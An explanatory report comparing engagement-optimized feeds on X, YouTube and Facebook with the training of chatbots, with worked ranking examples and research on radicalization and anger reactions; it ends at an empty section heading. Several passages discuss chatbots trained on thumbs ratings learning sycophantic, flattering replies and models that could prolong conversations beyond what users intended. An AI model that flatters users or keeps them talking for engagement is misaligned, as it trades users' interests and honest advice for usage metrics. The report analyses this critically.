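# Social media engagement optimization as a precedent for conversational AI

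## How feeds and chatbots are optimized for engagement

Engagement optimization means changing a product so that people use it more, and judging each change by measuring their use. Social media companies built their feeds this way during the 2010s. A feed is the stream of posts or videos a person sees when they open Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Software orders the feed by predicting what that person will do with each item. Critics have since accused the companies of amplifying outrage, deepening political division and harming teenagers. Some now expect similar problems from chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply to what a person types. Whether they are right depends partly on how companies build the two products and where people's behaviour feeds back into each.

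### What engagement is and why companies measure it

Engagement is observable use of a product, such as clicks, minutes spent, replies or return visits, whether or not the user benefits. People who work on ranking often use the word more narrowly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, uses "engagement" for actions on a single item, like a click or a comment, and "retention" for a user's choice to come back to the platform. A common measure of retention is daily active users, the number of people who use a product on a given day.

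Companies measure engagement mostly for practical reasons. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public debate, but its software cannot use these goals directly to choose which of two posts to show one person at one moment. Every post in a feed does, however, produce an immediate record of whether and how the user responded, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). This data costs little to collect, and there is far more of it than surveys can provide. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years produces reactions to more than half a million videos, counting the skipped ones. Engagement also plausibly increases revenue, since people who engage are more likely to return and see more advertisements.

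Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of what it actually wants. The proxy works rather well for the company's own purposes. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a long-running comparison group on Twitter whose members had chronological feeds and saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of engagement prediction, because the normal feeds also included quality measures and other terms.

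### How a feed ranks posts

X has published an unusual amount of its ranking system, so it makes a convenient example. According to X's documentation (2026), its "For You" feed first gathers candidates from two pools: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from other accounts that software matches to the user's past engagement. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked authors. Large platforms generally cut the pool to a few hundred candidates before ranking, because predicting behaviour for every available post would take too long.

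Next, a machine-learning model uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on each candidate post. These include liking, replying to, reposting or lingering on the post, as well as muting, blocking or reporting its author. The predictions are weak for any one person but accurate enough to matter across millions of people. On most platforms, Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the software recommends.

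The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

The company gives positive weights to actions it wants to encourage and negative weights to blocks and reports. The software sorts the candidates by score, adjusts the order somewhat so that one author does not fill the screen, and shows the top of the list. It then records what the user does, which extends the user's history and supplies new data for retraining the model.

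Twitter released its code in March 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* called this the first time a major platform had published an engagement formula. The formula gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). The small example below uses invented probabilities to show how much depends on these weights.

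| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.087** | **0.290** |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo as the claim, yet the claim scores more than three times as high, almost entirely because of replies. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights were unchanged, the claim would still score higher, at 0.12 to the photo's 0.07. The photo would rank first only if the reply weight were below about 2.2.

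People at the company choose how much weight a feed gives each kind of engagement, and users' behaviour does not determine these weights. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate even the weights that would best retain users. In 2018, Facebook chose to weight comments and reshares far more heavily than likes. X omitted the weights from the code it released in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) noted.

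Companies try out changes to a feed with A/B tests, randomized comparisons in which some users get a new version of a product and others the current one. So the phrase "optimized for engagement" can mean several things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four. Engagement can be:

- a goal for the whole company, such as daily active users;
- a team's target over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a group of users who never received the team's new features;
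- the standard a feature has to meet in a one- or two-week A/B test before launch;
- a term in the ranking formula.

A change to a feed can raise engagement in the short term but lower it in the long term. Facebook once removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years, it was less active. Even a two-year test can miss some harms. If a feed damages elections, the comparison group is affected too, so the two groups may look the same.

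### How a company makes a chatbot

A chatbot composes each reply piece by piece rather than sorting a pool of existing posts. Its likely replies depend heavily on training that finished before the conversation began.

The first stage is pre-training, in which engineers adjust a very large model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of writing. The resulting base model can continue a passage in almost any style but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then turns a base model into the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring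 responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal.

Some reward signals come from simple checks, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. Others depend on human judgement, but people cannot read everything a model writes during training. Companies therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. They typically show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the reward model to score the preferred response higher. The reward model's scores for new responses then serve as the reward signal.

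OpenAI combines signals of whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The company writes that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour. This closely resembles a feed, since in both cases people assign weights to measurable proxies and software optimizes for a high total. However, a feed applies the weights to existing posts each time someone opens the app, whereas a chatbot company applies them in training, before people use the model.

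Before release, OpenAI runs a candidate model through automated evaluations and safety checks, and experienced staff talk with it. A small number of users then try it in an A/B test. If the company is satisfied, it launches the model for everyone.

User behaviour can enter this process in at least three places. Engineers could pick fine-tuning examples from conversations that users rated highly or continued for longer, though OpenAI does not mention doing so. They can also turn users' reactions into a reward signal, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an April 2025 update that it soon withdrew. In the A/B test before release, OpenAI compares models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", which it does not define and which could include time spent or return visits. A company can therefore use time spent to choose between finished models even if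 it truthfully says that it does not train them to increase it.

The user behaviour a company trains a chatbot on affects which replies it learns to give. A thumbs-up records an opinion about one reply, so training on it favours replies that please. Training on minutes spent or return visits would favour replies that prolong the conversation or bring the user back. Neither kind of data measures whether the advice was good.

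### When people use what they do not value

Optimizing feeds and chatbots for engagement relies on behaviour as evidence of what people want, but that evidence can mislead. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of the gap between what users engage with and what they want. It begins with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host takes this for enthusiasm and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping to see it taken away. In the model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one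 appeals to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones.

Three quantities describe the content. Its average value, $v$, is what the reflective self gets from an item, to be set against $W$, what the same moment would be worth elsewhere. Its span, $q$, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more. Its "moreishness", $p$, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. A session then has two phases. In the first the user is benefiting; in the second the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. Expected session length $T$ and expected net benefit $S$ are

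$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the benefit is not negative. If it would be, the user stays away and both are zero.

When $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, a user facing no moreishness looks at five items on average and gets a net benefit of 5. If the company improves the content so that $q$ rises to 0.9, the average session grows to ten items and the net benefit to 10. If it instead leaves $q$ at 0.8 and raises $p$ to five-sixths, the average session also grows to ten items, but the net benefit drops to zero. An A/B test that measured session length would show the same gain from both changes. If the company raised $p$ any further, the user would quit, and a very heavy user would disappear from the usage data without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the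 most engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

Engagement can also rise because content takes longer to get through and is less valuable. One example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over six exchanges would be doing the same thing. But if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is roughly equal in value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. A company cannot tell which situation it is in from session lengths alone. It needs other evidence, such as users' answers about how long they had meant to stay.

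This work is theoretical and measures no actual platform. It assumes that items are independent of one another and that users can estimate what a visit will be worth to them. But it also assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, and the harm still occurs because the platform treats use as evidence of benefit. A chatbot company funded by subscriptions, with no advertising, could therefore make the same mistake as a feed if it trained or selected its models based on how much people used them.

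### What an argument from precedent has to show

Platformer's newsletter column *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* is a good example of the argument that social media feeds are a precedent for chatbots. It predicts that chatbots will become more engaging than feeds because they adapt to each user, have realistic voices and nearly always affirm what the user tells them. It criticizes social networks for taking far too long to admit that some heavy users fare terribly, and expresses hope that chatbot makers will do better.

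Social media can serve as a precedent for conversational AI only if the two share a mechanism like the one in the potato-chip model, where a company selects what people see using a proxy that diverges from their considered interests. It is not enough that both hold people's attention and come from technology companies.

The precedent also depends on evidence that this mechanism caused harm on social media. As the column acknowledges, this is unsettled. The US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that social networks can damage young people's mental health, while other studies have found no measurable effect on the population's well-being. A trend that coincided with the spread of ranked feeds is weak evidence, since much else changed in the same years. Comparing people who have engagement ranking with similar people who do not gives much stronger evidence.

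Finally, the precedent holds only if chatbots don't differ from feeds in a way that stops the same mechanism from working. This can vary by harm, so the precedent could hold for overuse but not for polarization. If feeds inflame politics, they do it by promoting some people's posts over others, and a chatbot in a private conversation has no such posts to promote. But it can still flatter the user or keep them talking longer than they intended.

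## YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as the proxy it optimized, and its engineers later published how the new system worked. Critics later blamed that system for radicalizing viewers, and researchers have since tested this claim on real viewing data.

### Why YouTube stopped ranking by clicks

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team prioritized the number of video views and trained the recommendation software to maximize clicks. Views rose quickly. But someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight, as Goodrow recalls in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. The viewer would then try another video, and the software counted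 each click as a success even when the video wasn't what the viewer wanted.

*Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (YouTube, March 2012) compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. The following week, YouTube made watch time the main measure for suggesting videos, although clicks still counted. It extended the change to search results in October.

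Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people were visiting the site and that they were watching for longer. In August, YouTube wrote that total viewing time had risen immediately and kept rising, but it gave no figures. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported instead that total time had fallen along with views. It gave an average of 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January. If views were down by 20%, those averages would imply about 7% less viewing overall, though the figures may not cover the same period. The claim of an immediate rise therefore depends on YouTube's own account. The company reported that watch time grew by 50% a year over the next few years, which reflects any growth in its audience as well as the new ranking.

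Some creators lost their income. One man who had quit his job to make misleading videos phoned Goodrow to complain that he could no longer pay his mortgage. Other creators shortened their videos, hoping that viewers would finish a larger share of them, or lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither tactic would reliably work, because it was optimizing for how much a video lengthened a viewer's whole session on the site.

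YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and it also stood to earn more from advertising when they watched longer. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato-chip model, sessions also lengthen when videos merely get harder to stop watching.

### How the watch-time model works

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, explain how YouTube used watch time to rank videos. One neural network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second network scores them. The second network learns from impressions, which are the times YouTube shows a user a video's thumbnail, whether or not the user clicks. The score is usually a simple function of expected watch time per impression, and engineers keep adjusting that function based on A/B tests.

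The engineers predicted those minutes by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case a click. The method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For a video with $N$ impressions and $k$ clicks, ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click as $k/(N-k)$.

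The engineers began weighting each clicked impression by how long the user then watched, and kept the weight of every unclicked impression at one. If they measure time in minutes, a click followed by ten minutes of viewing counts as ten clicks, and one followed by six seconds counts as a tenth of a click.

The simplest case is a model that has to assign one click probability, $p$, to every impression of a video. Let $T_i$ be the minutes watched after the $i$-th click. Training then looks for the $p$ that minimizes the weighted error

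$$L(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log p \; - \; (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds that the model learns:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-P}$$

Here $E[T]$ is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero minutes, and $P = k/N$ is the click rate. Most impressions do not lead to a click, so $1-P$ is close to 1 and the odds are close to $E[T]$. A method designed to predict clicks therefore approximately predicts watch time per impression.

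YouTube's network gives each impression a score, $x$, based on hundreds of facts about the user and the video. In logistic regression, $x$ is the logarithm of the odds, so the software computes the odds as $e^x$ and uses them as its estimate of watch time.

Two invented videos show how this changes a ranking.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 20 | 50 |
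| Minutes watched | 100 | 50 |
| Click rate | 2% | 5% |
| Learned odds | 100/980 = 0.102 | 50/950 = 0.053 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.100 | 0.050 |

B ranks well ahead by clicks, but A leads by almost two to one in watch time because its viewers stay for five minutes on average, compared with one minute for B. B could well be the man in his living room. But it could also be a one-minute clip that shows people exactly what they came for, while A takes five minutes to get to the point. The model would give the videos the same scores in either case.

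The approximation also overrates videos with very high click rates. If half of all impressions led to a click, the learned odds would be twice the actual watch time per impression.

To test the weighting, Covington and colleagues took pairs of videos that YouTube had shown to the same user on the same page, one clicked and one not. Whenever the model scored the unclicked video higher, they counted the minutes spent on the clicked one as mispredicted. Training without the watch-time weights raised this error by 4.1%. This is good evidence that the weights help predict watch time, but the test measured only minutes, not whether users were better off. Covington and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely observe satisfaction directly. YouTube had thumbs ratings and surveys, but the researchers trained the candidate network on completed views because there were vastly more of them.

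### Adding satisfaction surveys

Goodrow, by then a vice-president of engineering, described a broader set of measures in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). He admitted that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To detect viewing that people regret, YouTube asks some users to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Not everyone rates every video, so the company trains a model on the ratings it has to predict the missing ones. It checks the predictions against ratings it left out of the training data.

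In Goodrow's account, the software combines these predictions with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and the importance of each varies by user. If someone shares everything, including videos they rate poorly, their shares count for little. Goodrow was describing the system as of September 2021, and YouTube may have changed how it weighs them since.

Surveys also have a limit, because viewers can be very satisfied with videos that YouTube does not want to recommend. Goodrow gives the example of videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The company therefore pays people to judge whether videos are inaccurate, intolerant or harmful, and trains software to extend their judgements to the whole site. Since 2019 it has demoted "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so.

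Watch time dealt with misleading thumbnails but not with viewing that people regret. Surveys addressed that regret, but not whether the videos were accurate. Thumbs ratings of chatbot replies also fail to address accuracy.

Correcting a proxy can increase use. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them unrestricted. The company has not published the details of that test, but the result fits Facebook's experience, where removing quality terms from its ranking lowered activity in the long run.

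### The dispute over radicalization

The most serious charge against the watch-time system was that it led ordinary viewers towards political extremism. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching, and a year later the journalist Kevin Roose described how one man drifted into the far right through the site, as *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts. The idea was plausible because, by YouTube's own estimate, recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time.

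Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) provided early quantitative support in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. Some channels belonged to the "Alt-right", which they defined by its support for white supremacist ideas. Others belonged to two milder groups: the "Alt-lite", which disavows white supremacy but often flirts with related ideas, and the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects. The rest were ordinary media channels, included for comparison.

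The researchers then followed individual commenters from year to year. Of the people who had commented only on the milder channels in 2017, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video the next year, compared with around 5% or less of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder channels.

This is good evidence that many people moved from milder to more extreme channels, but not that recommendations caused the move. Alt-right channels published relatively little before 2016, so someone who already held alt-right views might have commented on milder videos first because there were more of them.

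Ribeiro and colleagues tested the recommendations separately, by simulating viewers who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations at random. About one viewer in 25 came across an Alt-right channel when the simulation used YouTube's lists of related channels, compared with about one in 2,000 when it used recommended videos. But the researchers collected these recommendations without logging in, so YouTube had not personalized them. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that audits of this kind probably underestimate radicalization, because a real user's choices affect what YouTube recommends next.

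*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) avoids that problem by using the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In an average month, about 0.05% of users watched mainly far-right political channels. That group did not grow, although far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. The group's members were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites outside YouTube.

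If recommendations pulled people towards the far right, far-right videos should become more common as a session goes on. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such increase in sessions of 20 videos or more. This test would not detect a slower drift over weeks, but they also tracked users from month to month. Those who switched groups moved from right to left more often than the reverse.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also recorded the page each user had visited just before a video. For far-right videos, that page was another YouTube video 36% of the time and an outside website 41% of the time. The researchers count the YouTube homepage, at 8%, as a separate route, but it also shows personalized recommendations. Adding it brings the share that could have come from recommendations to about 44%, still lower than the 51% for left-leaning mainstream channels. The true share may be higher, because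 users who keep several tabs open can make a recommended video look like an outside visit. The data covers only desktop computers.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) studied 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record which videos YouTube recommended to them and which ones they watched between July and December 2020. Most viewing of channels the researchers classed as "alternative" or extremist came from a small group who had expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment in earlier surveys. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among participants who did not subscribe to any such channel, only 3% followed a YouTube recommendation to a video from one.

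Chen and colleagues call this a lower bound and note that susceptible people may have been radicalized before the study began. The earlier surveys cannot rule this out, since most dated from 2018 and YouTube had been ranking by watch time since 2012. The category of "alternative" channels is also broad, and Joe Rogan's podcast alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time spent on them.

YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. The company reports that this cut US watch time on such videos by 70%, counting only views that came from recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel. Chen and colleagues point out that no one has independently checked this claim against behavioural data. The figure also leaves out recommendations to subscribers, who made up much of the audience in their study.

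Hosseinmardi and colleagues' records start before 2019, but they show only what people watched, not what YouTube offered them. Even so, the data is hard to reconcile with a system that steadily pushed ordinary viewers towards the far right, and fits better with a smaller effect on people who were already sympathetic. Members of the far-right group watched up to twice as much political video a month as people in the mainstream groups, so continuing to show them more of it would have suited a system built to maximize watch time.

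## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the leaked research on anger

YouTube switched from clicks to watch time because it thought watch time was the better proxy. Six years later, Facebook decided it had given too much weight to time spent, and began ranking News Feed posts by how much interaction they generated. Its researchers soon warned that the new formula favoured posts that started fights. Their memos became public in 2021 and provide an unusually full record of a company finding problems with its own proxy.

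### Why Facebook changed the News Feed

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. Mosseri (2018), who then led the News Feed team, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

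Facebook said the change was meant to improve people's wellbeing. A month earlier, its *Hard Questions* (2017) had reviewed research on whether time on social media is bad for people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research showed that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends. He expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook and some kinds of engagement.

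Time spent on Facebook had already fallen before the new ranking formula launched. Facebook started showing fewer viral videos in late 2017, and it told investors that its changes had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day (Facebook, 2018), or about 5% according to WGBH (2018). With 1.4 billion daily users, that is about two minutes each out of roughly 43.

Facebook also had a less publicized reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out exactly why the numbers fell, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people. The concern for wellbeing may still have been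 sincere. In an internal training video, one employee gave an ethical reason for cutting back on video as well as a business reason, that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

### The points formula

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz's CNN report on the internal documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes and others a few extra comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. So the points partly reflected whether a response led its recipient to post again, which the company needed but which is different from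 whether the response was meaningful.

The survey answers did not closely match the formula either. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the documents did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

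These were the main values at launch:

- a like earned 1 point;
- an emoji reaction, or a reshare with no added text, earned 5;
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30.

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. The two reports differ on replies to event invitations. Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

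The company used the total to measure success and arranged the News Feed to raise it. The real ranking score included many other signals, but the points alone can reorder two posts. In this invented example, 1,000 people see each post, and all the responses come from friends and count in full.

| Response | Points each | Photo of a new baby | Post attacking a school closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 100 | 20 |
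| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total responses** | | **113** | **57** |
| **Total points** | | **215** | **505** |

The school post gets more than twice as many points as the photo, despite getting half as many responses. Twelve comments account for 360 of its 505 points, and they would count the same whether the commenters were organizing a petition or insulting each other.

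If the people arguing were strangers, the closeness multipliers would cut the school post's score to about 152 points, and the photo would rank first. If they belonged to the same group, the school post would get about 253 points and stay ahead. If they were friends, the multipliers would not reduce its score.

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and generally increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted. But according to an internal note from November 2019 that Metz cites, people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, for instance watching videos, but neither report shows whether they did.

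Many users told Facebook in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018 that the quality of their feeds had gone down. But users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and staff judged those posts more trustworthy, so the part of the change that favoured friends seems to have done some good. The effects varied by country. In India the formula reduced daily use on Android phones, and by the end of September 2018 Facebook had identified 11 countries where it mixed in more video.

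### How the angry reaction lost its weight

Facebook added the "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions in February 2016. Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post (*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, 2021) that from 2017 the ranking software counted each of them as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", which suggests the post made a stronger impression. It told the news site Mashable at the time that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

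Before the 2018 launch, one employee asked whether the weighting would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to an account of the documents in the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio. The employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while a made-up headline about one political figure punching another would get angry faces and so perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible, but that the company was already working against engagement bait.

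In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions from five to four. Merrill and Oremus give no reason for this first cut. In April 2019 an employee wrote that political figures were "weaponizing" the angry reaction, though he and his colleagues admitted they did not have much evidence yet. Facebook also began demoting posts that drew a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents how widely it did so. By November, researchers had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on political and health posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news than on other posts about those topics.

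The angry face was also ambiguous. When a user once asked for a "dislike" button, Zuckerberg replied publicly that they could use the angry face. In December 2019, a researcher pointed out that the software treated that same click as evidence that the user wanted more, and gave it four times the weight of a like.

In 2019, staff proposed several times that anger be given less weight than other emotions, and one suggested removing the angry button. Managers held back because they did not want to pass judgement on different emotions, and some employees argued that posts that make people angry can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook instead cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5, after further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends.

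That summer another internal report found that "angry" and "haha" were very common on misinformation and toxic posts. Metz reports that staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly, and settled on 0. Facebook approved this in September 2020, for launch around 1 October. "Love" would now count as two likes. "Sad" would count as two according to Merrill and Oremus, but one according to the account in Canal Meio.

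Company data scientists then found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, but were just as active as before. This is better evidence than the earlier findings, which showed only that angry reactions and bad posts tended to occur together. It still does not isolate the effect of the angry reaction, because Facebook adjusted the other reactions at the same time and stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

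The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article calling the Post's headline misleading because Facebook had boosted all the reactions equally and people used "love" about 25 times as often as "angry". Those facts are correct, and they rule out the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger. At five points per reaction, "love" would have contributed about 55 billion points and "angry" about 2 billion, based on the weekly totals in a 2020 document. But Facebook ranks posts against each other within each person's feed, and the angry points went disproportionately to the posts that Facebook was trying to suppress.

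The angry reaction probably mattered less than comments did. If all 20 reactions to the school post were angry faces, setting their weight to zero would leave it with 405 points, still well ahead of the photo.

### What publishers and parties began to post

Ranking selects from posts that people have already written, but publishers and politicians who learn what it promotes can also change what they write. This affects even users whose feeds are not ranked.

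Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing it or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". He was not neutral, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook and its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would choose to profit from this.

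Political parties told Facebook much the same thing. In an internal report from April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using what worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions, and a passage quoted by CBS News describes the shift as "leading them into more extreme policy positions".

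These are self-reports from people with an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning. The Polish figure is one team's estimate, and no outside researcher appears to have counted the posts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway. Still, parties in several countries complained independently, and they were admitting to something unflattering. The shift toward negative posts was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

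An A/B test would miss most of an effect like this. Suppose a party moves from 50% to 80% negative posts, and ranking makes a negative post twice as likely to appear as a positive one. The party's posts in a ranked feed would be 67% negative before it adapts and 89% negative afterwards. If Facebook then gave some users an unranked feed, 80% of the party's posts there would be negative, so the test would measure an effect of nine percentage points. The full effect, compared with a world in which the party had never seen the ranking, would be 39 points.

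Nothing quite like this happens in an ordinary chatbot conversation, because outside authors do not compete for a place in the replies.

### The fixes Facebook adopted and declined

Facebook's "integrity" teams, which worked on the quality of content, were more concerned about reshares than about emojis. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", where a post reaches someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of its author. Colleagues later focused on a term in the ranking called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rank high in a user's feed because of how strangers were likely to respond after the user shared it.

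Early tests showed that reducing this term for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team responsible, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to her notes, he was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for wellbeing, but two years later it was turning down a fix for harmful content to protect the metric.

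In 2019, a Facebook data scientist also discovered that post scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion. Facebook usually demoted a suspect post by halving its score, which still left a billion-point post at the top. The company also gave live video up to 600 times the weight of a like to encourage people to use the feature. Merrill and Oremus report that it lowered the cap to 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

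In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering in charge of the feed, said that for subjects like politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. By then the company was also expanding its use of surveys about which posts people found valuable, as Benton (2021) reported in *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want*.

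### Haugen's disclosure and the company's reply

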